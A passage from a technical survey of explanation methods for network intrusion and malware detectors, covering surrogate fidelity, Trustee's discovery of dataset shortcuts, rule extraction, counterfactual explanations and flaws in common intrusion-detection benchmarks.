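The difference is about 4.5-fold for PDF malware, less than the order of magnitude Guo and colleagues describe. The comparison also favours LEMNA, because its six linear models can fit more closely than a single one, but the analyst sees the coefficients of only one of them.

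Tests that changed the input give more direct evidence. When the researchers blanked the five bytes that LEMNA ranked highest, the function-start detectors kept their original verdict in at most 25% of cases. Copying a PDF's top five features into a file of the opposite class changed that file's verdict in 75% of cases. On the PDF classifier, LIME did no better than choosing features at random. LEMNA did worse in later tests by other researchers.

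Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the detectors. One network had missed a function start because of the nearby bytes 50 fd, which usually occur in the middle of a function. To correct such errors, they retrained the networks with added samples in which random values replaced the misleading features. On 3,000 PDF files, the malware detector then missed 10 malicious files instead of 28 and raised 5 false alarms instead of 13. The errors they patched seem to have come from the same test files, so the improvement on new files may be smaller.

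### How a surrogate can match 97% of verdicts and miss most alerts

A global surrogate is often a decision tree, because people can follow its branches. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the detector. Suppose a detector labels 50 of 1,000 flows as attacks, and a tree disagrees with it on 30 of those 50 and on no other flows. The tree's fidelity is 97%, but it matches the detector on only 20 of the 50 flows labelled as attacks.

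| | Tree: attack | Tree: benign |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: attack | 20 | 30 |
| Detector: benign | 0 | 950 |

The tree reproduces 20 of the 50 alerts. It labels the other 30 benign, so it cannot show an analyst why the detector raised them. A tree that labelled every flow benign would still have a fidelity of 95%.

Other fidelity measures do not necessarily reveal the problem. *ReasonX* (2026) defines fidelity for each leaf of the tree as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same output there. In the example, the attack leaves would score 100% and the benign leaves about 97% on average, because the 30 alerts the tree misses are spread among 950 benign flows. The F1 score would be 0.57 for the attack class but 0.98 for the benign class. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an average error, so lower is better. Developers should therefore state how they measured fidelity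 and report it separately for the detector's alerts.

### Trustee and the shortcuts it exposed

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces Trustee, a program that turns a detector into a small decision tree. The team built it to find out whether published detectors had learned to recognise attacks or only quirks of their datasets.

Trustee labels a dataset with the detector's own outputs, draws a random part of it (30% is the suggested start) and trains a tree on most of that part. It then adds the held-out examples on which the tree and detector disagree to the data, labelled with the detector's outputs, so that later trees train on more of the difficult cases. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity. That tree may have hundreds of nodes, so Trustee cuts it down to the *k* branches that handle the most examples. It repeats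 the whole procedure about ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others. This last step reduces the risk of returning a misleading tree caused by an unlucky sample. In 50 runs without this step, a few trees agreed with the rest on only about 80% of inputs.

One detector was a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session. Its reported precision and recall were close to 100%. Trustee produced a decision tree with three tests, each on a single byte, that matched all the network's classifications on the test data. All the non-VPN recordings contained an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not, so the same byte position held different information in the two classes. For example, byte 49 was the protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a hardware address in the others.

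Jacobs and colleagues then altered those three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble ordinary traffic. According to the tree, the network should have misclassified all the altered recordings, but its average F1 score stayed at 0.955. The network had learned other shortcuts too, and its score dropped to 0.734 when they altered the first 64 bytes and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128. The tree had led the researchers to a real flaw in the data, but despite its perfect fidelity, it did not accurately describe how the network made its decisions.

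The other cases show similar flaws:

- **Heartbleed.** This attack exploits a software flaw to read a server's memory. A random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset of simulated attacks, recognised it perfectly, though the test data held only three examples. The tree separated the attack by the size of the server's largest reply. Without that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the simulated attacker never closed the connection. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that did close it, and the forest missed all of them.
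- **nPrintML.** This detector treats every bit of the packet headers as a feature, 4,480 in all, and had an F1 score of 0.999 on the same dataset. Its tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that starts at a value set by the operating system. The attack machines ran different systems from one another and sat outside the network, so the counter gave them away. On traffic from a university campus, the average F1 score was 0.282.
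- **Kitsune.** This set of autoencoders detected the Mirai botnet mainly by the number of packets per time window. When the researchers spread the malicious packets out over time, the anomaly scores fell into the range of normal traffic.

Jacobs and colleagues warn that these detectors are not a representative sample, because the study could include only work with public code and data. A shortcut revealed by a tree is good evidence against a detector once a test on altered or new data confirms it, but a tree with no obvious shortcut is much weaker evidence in the detector's favour.

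Developers can use such trees to decide what data to collect next. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes three iterations of this process. In the first, the trees for four different kinds of model had identical upper parts, which relied on a shortcut, the time-to-live field. In the second, all the models used another shortcut, the initial window size, and in the third the trees showed no obvious shortcut. That all four models learned the same shortcut suggests that the fault lay in the data and that switching to another black-box model would not have helped. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) still lists header fields, timing and IP addresses as likely shortcuts in classifiers of encrypted traffic.

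### Where a rule comes from

Papers tend to use "rule-based explanation" for three different things, and a rule such as "If the connection rate is above 100 a second and more than 80% of attempts go unanswered, raise an alert" could be any of them.

It may be part of an interpretable detector. In that case the rule produced the alert, and there is no question of fidelity.

*Decompositional* methods derive rules for individual units or layers of a neural network and then combine them. Suppose a unit adds 4 if the rate is high, 3 if most attempts go unanswered and 1 if the flow is short, and switches on if the total is at least 6. It then switches on exactly when the rate is high and most attempts go unanswered, whatever the length of the flow. Real units usually give graded outputs, so the method has to approximate them as on or off. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) describes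 an algorithm by Zilke and colleagues that extracts rules for each layer of a deep network and merges them into rules about the inputs.

*Pedagogical* methods fit rules to a detector's outputs without examining its internals. TREPAN, developed by Craven and Shavlik in the 1990s, is an early example, and Trustee works in the same way. *UNAD+* (2026) fits a decision tree to a random-forest intrusion detector and reads rules off the tree. Pedagogical methods apply to any model, and *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reports that they need less computation than decompositional ones. But the rules at best match the detector's outputs, and they may use features that the detector ignores. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) covers hybrids of the two approaches.

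The same tree-learning algorithm produces an interpretable detector when trained on true labels and a surrogate when trained on another detector's outputs. This is also true of two rule-learning methods in XAI toolkits.

*Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) presents an algorithm that learns a short list of rules and raises an alert if any one of them applies. It tries to minimise a penalty of one point for each missed attack and one point for every rule that each benign example satisfies. The list must also stay within a complexity limit, where a rule counts as one plus its number of conditions, so the port-scan rule above counts as three. Forty yes-or-no features allow about a trillion possible rules, too many to list, so the algorithm starts with a few. It solves an easier version of the problem that permits fractions of a rule, then searches for a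 missing rule that would lower the penalty. When no such rule exists, it has a lower bound on the penalty of any allowed list, and it selects whole rules from those it has generated. On large datasets it has to take approximate steps, so the bound is no longer guaranteed. In a comparison with three other methods, it gave the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven of 15 general datasets.

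RuleFit (Friedman and Popescu, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, 2008) adds up the contributions of its rules instead. It grows many small trees, turns every node below the root into a rule, and uses a lasso to select and weight the rules. It can also include ordinary linear terms (*Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data*, 2019). The port-scan detector has this form, with one rule for a high rate, one for a high unanswered share and one for both together. Such a model is easy to read with three rules but not with 300, because a single flow may satisfy dozens of them.

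### Using an interpretable model from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should avoid surrogates where decisions have serious consequences. She reasons that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users cannot tell when. A surrogate may also reach the same outputs from different features. Her example is a linear model that journalists at ProPublica fitted to COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Their model depended on race, but this did not show that COMPAS did, because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

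The argument about different features is the strongest of these, and the VPN detector supports it. The 90% argument is weaker because a surrogate can match a detector's verdicts without giving the correct reasons for them. The VPN tree agreed every time and was still an incomplete guide to the network. The argument about complete faithfulness does not rule out partial explanations. A developer who changes one byte and sees the verdict flip learns something true about the detector without having a copy of it.

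Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results and correct the data brought significant improvements. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use a black box only after proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

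Jacobs and colleagues reply that inherently interpretable models are generally impractical for network security, because the data are so rich that researchers increasingly depend on black boxes to find the relevant patterns. But the detectors they examined got much of their accuracy from shortcuts, so the detectors' scores are poor evidence that the task needs a black box. An interpretable model trained on the same data could have learned the same shortcuts, but a developer would have seen them without an extra tool.

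Direct comparisons from other fields suggest that interpretable models are often only slightly less accurate than black boxes, and sometimes no less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable additive model had 0.900. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an interpretable boosting model scored 0.843, within about 0.001 of the leading black boxes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate by only a limited margin.

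There is less evidence from security. *Multi-Granular Discretization for Interpretable Generalization in Precise Cyberattack Identification* (2025) reports that a rule-based detector caught every previously unseen attack in one dataset, but that result alone does not show how often it raised false alarms. Rudin's claim also fits flow records, which have named features, better than it fits the raw bytes that the function-start detector reads, which mean little individually.

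Even a small loss of accuracy can create a lot of extra work when attacks are rare. On the network described earlier, with a million flows a day, suppose an interpretable detector catches the same attacks but flags 1.2% of benign flows instead of 1%. It would raise about 2,000 more false alerts a day, which would take analysts about 167 hours to check at five minutes each. Its readable rules would have to save them about 50 seconds on every alert to offset this extra time.

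## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of an alert is the nearest input to which the detector would have given the other verdict. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions about people, who could use them to understand a decision, contest it or obtain a different one in future. For a detector with score *f*, an alert threshold *t* and a flagged input *x*, the task is to

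minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) < *t* and *x*′ ∈ *V*,

where *d* is a distance and *V* is the set of inputs that could really occur. The explanation consists of the differences between *x* and *x*′.

If the alert threshold in the port scan example is 0.5, either of two changes clears the alert. Returning the connection rate to baseline lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.25, and returning the unanswered share to baseline lowers it to 0.35. The Shapley values of 0.50 and 0.40 do not show this, because they could be almost the same for a detector whose alert cleared only after both changes.

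The features need not go all the way back. If the score between the corners follows the formula used earlier for Integrated Gradients, with 0 as the baseline and 1 as the value in the alert, these are the smallest changes that bring it down to the threshold:

| Distance | Reduction in rate | Reduction in unanswered share |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 0.64 | 0 |
| Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | 0.44 | 0.33 |

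*Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations* (Evangelatos, Veroni and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends the sum when the explanation should involve few features. An analyst will usually find one changed feature easier to check than 30 slightly changed ones.

### Explaining a detector's mistakes

Researchers have explained few detectors this way. Of the 17 explanation methods that Bhusal and colleagues list, only one is counterfactual. An early study, *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic, 2018), dealt with records that a detector had misclassified. For such a record *x*₀, the method finds the nearest record *x̂* that the detector assigns to the correct class:

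minimise (*x̂* − *x*₀)ᵀ *Q* (*x̂* − *x*₀) subject to class(*x̂*) = correct class and *x*min ≤ *x̂* ≤ *x*max.

The matrix *Q* sets the penalty for changing each feature, and the bounds are each feature's lowest and highest values in the training data. The search uses the classifier's gradients, so it works for neural networks but not for ordinary decision trees.

Marino and colleagues used NSL-KDD, a public benchmark of connection records, with 124,926 for training and 16,557 for testing. The classes were normal traffic, probes and denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system to make it unavailable to others. A linear classifier labelled 93.6% of the test records correctly and a neural network 95.5%. For each model, the researchers averaged the changes over all the normal records it had mistaken for denial of service. Many connections to the same host, short durations and few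 successful logins had led both models to this error. All these records had a duration of zero. Most also used a service labelled "private", and the search changed the service in almost all of them.

A developer could respond by collecting more examples of short, harmless connections. But the method needs the correct label, so it is better suited to reviewing known errors than new alerts. The researchers themselves judged that the explanations match expert knowledge, and did not test them on analysts.

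### What must be present and what must be absent

A contrastive explanation lists the features that must be present for the verdict to hold and those that must be absent. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, take the idea from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no phlegm or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The three symptoms are *pertinent positives*, and the missing phlegm and chills are *pertinent negatives*.

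To find pertinent negatives, their method adds something, δ, to the input *x*₀ and solves

minimise *c* · *L*(*x*₀ + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖*x*₀ + δ − *AE*(*x*₀ + δ)‖₂².

The loss *L* is low when the model assigns the new input to a different class. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to few features. The last term penalises inputs that an autoencoder, *AE*, reconstructs badly, because they are probably unlike real data. For pertinent positives, δ is part of the original input, and the model must assign that part alone to the original class.

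Suppose each port-scan feature is either raised or not. The alert's pertinent positives are then both features together, because neither alone brings the score to 0.5. A computer with only a raised connection rate scores 0.35 and gets a benign verdict. Its pertinent negative is a raised unanswered share, the absent feature that would have changed the verdict to an alert.

Under Dhurandhar and colleagues' definition, pertinent negatives only add things, whereas counterfactuals can also remove them. The port-scan alert has two counterfactuals but no pertinent negative, because both remove something. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual, which is not quite true under this definition.

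Mane and Rao (2021), in *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework*, applied the method to a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. For one connection that the network had classified as normal, changing three of the 122 inputs made the network classify it as an attack, with a probability of 0.82. On a scale from 0 to 1, the duration rose from 0.00003 to 0.02, a count of suspicious actions from 0 to 0.12, and the rate of connection errors at the destination from 0 to 0.03. The connection would have lasted several hundred times as long, though all three changes look tiny on this scale. An analyst needs the values in seconds and counts to judge whether a change is small.

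The pertinent positives they report for another connection are harder to accept. Four of the five values are higher than in the connection itself. Two of those four features are 0.02 in the explanation but were 0 in the connection, so they cannot be the part of the input that justified the verdict.

### An anomaly and its nearest normal reference

An anomaly detector has not learned what attacks look like, so a counterfactual for its alert is simply an input that it accepts as normal. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, call this input the reference and look for it by solving

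minimise ‖*x*\* − *x*‖₂ + λ‖*x*\* − *x*‖₀ subject to *E*(*x*\*) < *t* and 0 ≤ *x*\* ≤ 1,

where *E* is an autoencoder's reconstruction error and ‖·‖₀ counts the changed features. Minimising that count directly is intractable, so the method works in rounds. In each one it follows gradients towards a nearby input with an acceptable error, keeps the most influential change and undoes the others. At the end it keeps only the *K* most important changes.

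Shortening the list of changed features can make the reference anomalous again. Han and colleagues therefore measured how often changing only the features on the shortened list still made an anomaly normal. With 10% of the features, DeepAID's rate was more than 50% higher than those of the other methods, which included LIME, LEMNA and DeepLIFT. Using a reference taken directly from the training data worked poorly.

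In one test, Kitsune, the set of autoencoders mentioned earlier, raised an alert when an infected machine was scanning its local network for other machines. Three of the five features in the alert's explanation are below, with rounded values.

| Feature | Alert | Normal reference |
|---|---|---|
| Packets from the same source, 5-second window | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Packets from the same source, 0.1-second window | 300 | 100 |
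| Standard deviation of packet length, 5-second window | 0.1 | 10 |

One machine was sending a great many packets of almost identical length, which fits a scan. This interpretation depended on the operator already knowing what the attack was, so the example does not show that an analyst could have identified it from the table.

A second case is better evidence because it led to a repair whose effect was measured. Some false alarms had feature values of about 10²⁸ where the reference had values of 10 or less. Han and colleagues traced these values to an approximation in Kitsune's feature-extraction code and replaced it with an exact calculation. False alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, while correct detections fell only from 66,597 to 66,476. A developer might have noticed such large values without DeepAID, but would have had to look through more than 100 features.

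The approach also works on logs. DeepLog, another anomaly detector, predicts the next event in a sequence. For one of its alerts, the reference differed from the flagged sequence by a single event, with a routine message in place of "Failed to transfer block".

### Flows and programs that could not exist

A counterfactual can keep every feature within its limits and still be impossible. Suppose a counterfactual flow has a smallest packet of 900 bytes and a largest packet of 400. Both values may be common in the training data, so the flow would satisfy Marino and colleagues' bounds. The detector would still score it, but no network could produce it, and an analyst could learn nothing from it about what harmless traffic would have looked like.

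A counterfactual can contain feature values that contradict each other. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2025) explains a flow of two packets totalling 1,162 bytes. One of its counterfactuals, which the detector classified as benign, has a single packet, a maximum packet length of zero and a total of 77,926 bytes.

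Their study is nevertheless the broadest comparison of counterfactual methods for intrusion detection. Their own method uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the flow and then removes it in steps, steering each step towards a benign verdict. A faster version needs 250 steps instead of 2,500. For 1,000 attack flows from each dataset, the table shows the share for which each method found at least one counterfactual that changed the verdict, and the average number of features changed.

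| Method | UNSW-NB15 (34 features) | CIC-DDoS-2019 (32 features) | CIC-IDS-2017 (49 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DiCE, which makes random changes | 99%, 33.2 | 4%, 3.8 | 100%, 3.6 |
| VCNet, a generative network | 97%, 34.0 | 97%, 20.2 | 93%, 30.0 |
| Diffusion, faster version | 100%, 17.9 | 99%, 16.3 | 100%, 30.7 |

The diffusion method reliably changes the classification, but it alters at least half the features, which is a lot for an analyst to read. DiCE gave much shorter explanations on CIC-IDS-2017 but took about 36 seconds per flow, compared with half a second for diffusion. The zeros for the oldest method may be partly due to the settings of the public software used to run it.

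Galwaduge and Samarabandu also scored plausibility by how isolated each counterfactual was from its neighbours. Their methods scored well on average, so a good score evidently does not rule out impossible flows. It would be safer to change the packets themselves and recalculate the features, or at least to reject any result that breaks a known rule, for example by having a minimum above the maximum.

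*Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026) gives counterfactuals for a detector for networks of medical devices. The counterfactual for a ransomware flow changed five of 16 features, including the connection's state, which went from half-open to completed. A completed connection needs packets in both directions, so the packet counts have to agree with the new state. The counterfactual for a denial-of-service flow changed four of 61 features.

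The paper concludes from these small numbers and large changes that the detector relies on genuine signs of attack. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Temporal Graph Learning with Digital Twin--Guided Adaptive Deception* (2026), which restricts the search to inputs resembling the training data, draws the same conclusion about another detector. But a detector that relied on a shortcut, such as the address of one laboratory machine, would produce the same pattern, because its counterfactuals would make a large change to a single feature.

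Programs are harder to change than flows. Suppose a counterfactual for the torch app changes "calls the function that sends a text" from 1 to 0. This is one edit to the feature list, but other code may depend on that call, and the app might crash on opening without it. The new verdict would then be right only because a program that cannot run is harmless. The counterfactual still describes the detector correctly, since the detector uses only the features, but a developer would have to build and run the changed program before presenting it as a benign version of the app.

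Some malware detectors analyse graphs, such as graphs of which functions in a program call each other. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) describes counterfactual methods for graphs, but two of them, MMACE and MEG, were designed for molecules, and rules about which atoms can bond do not help determine whether a modified program still works.

### When several answers are equally near

If distance means the number of changed features, the port-scan alert has two nearest counterfactuals. In one, the alert would have cleared at a normal connection rate, so the analyst might look for a program that opens too many connections. In the other, it would have cleared if more connection attempts had been answered, so the analyst might check for an outdated address list. Both are true, and an analyst whose software showed only one could easily miss the other line of inquiry.

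Evangelatos and colleagues met this problem with security alerts from internet-connected devices. Their method minimises

‖Δ‖₂ + λ Σ *w*ᵢ|Δᵢ| + μ|*f*(*x* + Δ) − *c*|,

where Δ is the change, *c* the target score and *w*ᵢ an extra cost for altering security-critical feature *i*. The search sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that it does not get stuck. Across repeated runs, the changes to features such as firmware age, open ports and packet loss varied more than with either of the two methods used for comparison. Evangelatos and colleagues attribute this to different but equally valid counterfactuals, which is reasonable, but it sits awkwardly with their claim that the method is stable.

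Penalising changes to some features more than others is also questionable in an explanation. If open ports caused the alert, a high penalty on changing them pushes the search towards features that mattered less. Such penalties make sense when someone intends to carry out the change, but they may mislead an analyst who wants to know why the alert fired.

Showing several counterfactuals avoids choosing one arbitrarily, but each should first be checked to confirm that it changes the verdict. On CIC-DDoS-2019, the faster diffusion method generated ten counterfactuals per flow, of which an average of only 3.9 changed the verdict. Galwaduge and Samarabandu also condensed their counterfactuals into general rules by training a decision tree to separate them from the attacks. They claim in the abstract that these rules filter out attacks effectively, but state later that they did not test this. Because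 the tree learned from generated flows, the rules would need testing on real benign traffic before anyone used them to block connections.

### Adversarial examples and disclosure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Finding one can use almost the same mathematics as finding a counterfactual. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their solutions can be otherwise. Marino and colleagues took their optimisation problem from research on adversarial attacks, and note that it could be used to deceive the detector by targeting a wrong class instead of the correct one.

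An attacker changes an input so that the verdict changes but the input remains an attack. A counterfactual explanation should help its reader understand the decision, and it is most informative when the verdict changes because the input has become harmless. In the port-scan example, the score should fall if the computer stops scanning. If the score fell while the scan continued, the same calculation would have exposed a weakness in the detector.

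*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (2024) recommends using counterfactuals to find changes that could let malware escape detection, so that developers can strengthen the model. But the same information would help the malware's author. A counterfactual is riskier to disclose than most attributions because it gives specific values at which the alert stops.

A security team therefore has good reason to share counterfactuals only with its own analysts and developers, and not with the owner of a blocked file or connection. Naming the features without their values would reveal less, but it would also remove much of what distinguishes a counterfactual from an attribution. But a bank customer locked out by a fully automated fraud detector may have a right under the GDPR to learn how different data would have changed the result.

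## Explaining network intrusion detectors

Most research on explaining intrusion detectors uses feature attribution. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of work from 2020 to 2024 that found Tree SHAP was the dominant method for tree ensembles in industrial use.

In a typical study, researchers train a detector on part of a public dataset of labelled network flows and measure its accuracy on the rest. They then run SHAP or LIME on a sample of its predictions, rank the features by average absolute attribution and argue that the top ones make sense. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023), in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, note that most papers on learned intrusion detectors follow a set pattern, and explanation studies add the last three steps.

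Such a ranking can show which features the detector relied on for those flows, relative to a chosen baseline, but not whether those features are actually related to the attacks or would identify the same attacks on another network. Researchers often check the ranking only by judging for themselves whether it looks sensible.

Some early studies varied this design. Wang and colleagues (2020) combined SHAP explanations of single verdicts with explanations of the model's overall behaviour. Mahbooba and colleagues (2021) trained a decision tree on NSL-KDD, whose rules people could read. FAIXID, a framework from the same period, applied different explanation methods at different stages of the analysis. Barnard and colleagues fed the SHAP values of one detector into a second-stage autoencoder and reported 93.28% accuracy on NSL-KDD. This result suggests that SHAP values contain information a second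 model can use, but it measures detection, not whether a person who reads the values will understand an alert correctly.

### The benchmarks and their flaws

Three datasets appear again and again in this research.

| Dataset | Origin | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Connection records that descend from a network simulation of the late 1990s for DARPA, a US defence research agency | No modern attacks |
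| UNSW-NB15 (2015) | Nine classes of attack, produced with a commercial traffic generator | Two features unrelated to how the attacks work separate them from benign traffic with 98% accuracy |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Staged attacks and simulated users on a small test network | All the denial-of-service attacks request the same web page |

In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) audited seven network intrusion detection system (NIDS) datasets, including UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017, for "smells", a programmers' term for signs of poor design. They left out NSL-KDD because researchers had long known that its DARPA source was faulty. Flood's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (2025), gives the full results.

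The audit looked for six warning signs:

- attack flows that are nearly identical to one another
- features that give an attack away for reasons unrelated to how it works
- attack classes with no clear definition
- wrong labels
- attacks that failed, for example because they targeted a closed port
- variety that comes only from network faults, such as lost packets

All seven datasets had serious problems. In CIC-IDS2017, every denial-of-service attack requested the Apache web server's default page. The server therefore sent back about 11,595 bytes in 97% of these flows, and no benign flow had that total. Flood compared LUCID, a neural network that uses 100 inputs per flow, with a random forest that used only two size totals and the flow's duration. Both had an accuracy of 0.997. Without the failed connection attempts, the random forest made no errors.

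In UNSW-NB15, the two revealing features are the protocol and the time-to-live value, the counter that also identified the attack machines in the nPrintML case. A different problem is that the documentation describes the "Generic" class as attacks on block ciphers, a type of encryption, but most of its flows are domain name lookups. An analyst who trusted that description would misread even a faithful explanation of a "Generic" alert.

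To measure how common such giveaways are, Flood trained a separate random forest on each feature and recorded the best F1 score for each attack class.

| Dataset | Attack class | Best F1 with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | DoS Hulk (a flood of web requests) | 1.00 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Botnet | 1.00 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Port scan | 0.98 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Infiltration | 0.75 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Generic | 1.00 |
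| UNSW-NB15 | Reconnaissance | 0.95 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Exploits | 0.88 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Fuzzers (malformed inputs) | 0.66 |

A high score alone does not prove that a feature is spurious, since some floods really are easy to recognise. In the 2018 successor to CIC-IDS2017, the initial window size, a setting each computer sends when it opens a connection, identified the Hulk flood almost perfectly, but a model trained on that feature recognised no Hulk flows in the 2017 data. The attack tool was the same, so the link between window size and the attack must have come from the test network.

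*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* also reports errors in both CIC datasets at every stage, from staging the attacks to labelling the flows. According to Bouke and colleagues, an audit by Engelen and colleagues found that labelling faults in CIC-IDS2017 made some attacks separable by a single value, such as a flow duration of zero. Newer datasets exist, but many remain largely unknown and unanalysed, according to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025).

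Few users of these datasets look for such faults. Flood and a colleague reviewed 38 papers, most from leading security conferences, that used the seven datasets, and counted 28 that included no critical analysis connecting the important features to how the attack works.

### What a plausible ranking is worth

A developer who trains a detector on CIC-IDS2017 might find that the number of bytes the server returns is the top feature for denial of service. The detector may have learned only the size of one web page, even though the feature seems sensible because a flood of requests should produce a lot of traffic. It would then miss the same attack on any other page, even if the attribution were faithful.

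A plausible feature ranking is weak evidence that a detector is sound. Suppose that half of all detectors depend on spurious features, and that the top-ranked features look sensible for 80% of sound detectors and 60% of flawed ones. A sensible-looking ranking then lowers the probability that a detector is flawed from 50% to 43%, while an odd-looking one raises it to 67%. Rankings are therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out, and a sensible-looking ranking becomes weaker evidence as the dataset's shortcuts look more natural.

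Consistent feature rankings do little to show that a detector has avoided shortcuts. Bouke and colleagues trained tree ensembles on five different splits of each of four benchmarks and compared the order in which SHAP ranked the features. The rank correlation was 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 means identical order. This is useful evidence that the ranking does not depend on chance differences between training samples, but a shortcut present throughout a dataset would also rank highly in every split.

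Removing a suspicious feature and retraining is more informative. CADE is designed to recognise kinds of attack that were absent from its training data. Its developers tested it on the 2018 CIC dataset and included each flow's timestamp. Each attack in that dataset took place within a short period, so the timestamp could help identify it. Flood and a colleague repeated the tests without the timestamp.

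| Unfamiliar attack | Original data, with timestamp | Original data, without | Corrected data, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Hulk flood | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The F1 scores show that the timestamp accounted for most of the success in detecting password guessing. CADE could detect infiltration without the timestamp once other researchers had corrected the dataset, so a low score after removing a feature can also result from errors elsewhere in the data.

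Developers can also test detectors on attacks that differ from the training examples. Flood generated new Hulk denial-of-service traffic with 60 combinations of page size and bandwidth, which would expose a detector that had memorised one page. Bouke and colleagues withheld whole families of attacks from training. Their detectors caught none of the withheld attacks, but the weighted F1 score stayed above 0.998 because it gives common classes more weight and most flows were benign. A SHAP ranking from such a detector could look reasonable and would not show that the detector missed these attacks.

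### Attacks on connected devices

Studies published in 2026 still rely mainly on staged attacks rather than alerts from a working security team. One reason may be that few such teams use these detectors. Kumar and Thing (2024), who evaluated how explainable leading deep-learning detectors are, describe a noticeable reluctance to deploy them in production because they are opaque.

Ozechi and Okonkwoabutu (2026), in *Explainable Threat Attribution for IoT Networks Using Conditional SHAP and Flow Behavior Modelling*, studied attacks on connected devices such as cameras and sensors. They took about a million flows from the public dataset CICIoT2023 and grouped its 34 labels into benign traffic and seven types of attack. Their gradient-boosted trees had a macro F1 score (the unweighted average across classes) of 0.86, but missed 44% of password-guessing attacks and 47% of web attacks.

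"Conditional" in the title refers to the separate SHAP plots for each class, not to the conditional treatment of absent features described earlier. Separate plots are useful because a feature may count towards one attack and against another. The time between packets was the most influential feature overall, and short gaps pushed predictions towards flooding attacks, as one would expect.

The researchers did not measure the quality of the explanations, and they misinterpreted some of them. For each class, they plotted how an input with average feature values moved the class's score away from its starting point. A fall in the score is evidence against the class, but they interpreted similar falls in opposite ways.

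| Class | Starting score | Final score | Interpretation in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed denial of service | 5.61 | 6.18 | Supports the class |
| Password guessing | −2.38 | −7.65 | Supports the class |
| Web attacks | −2.11 | −6.56 | Supports the class |
| Mirai botnet | −1.77 | −6.37 | Counts against the class |

The score for distributed denial of service rises, while the scores for all seven other classes fall. This would happen if every plot explained the same average flow, because distributed denial of service makes up over 70% of the data. If so, the plot for password guessing shows why an average flow is *not* password guessing. The accompanying text still describes a coherent attack pattern, so a convincing account of an attribution is poor evidence that someone has read the attribution correctly.

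### Explanations as forensic evidence

An investigator may have to defend an explanation in court, long after the attack. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, designed a system for this purpose. It keeps the original traffic recordings unchanged, logs every processing step and trains the detector on artificial flows that imitate the recorded ones. The detector is a tree ensemble that labels flows only as malicious or benign, and Tree SHAP explains each label.

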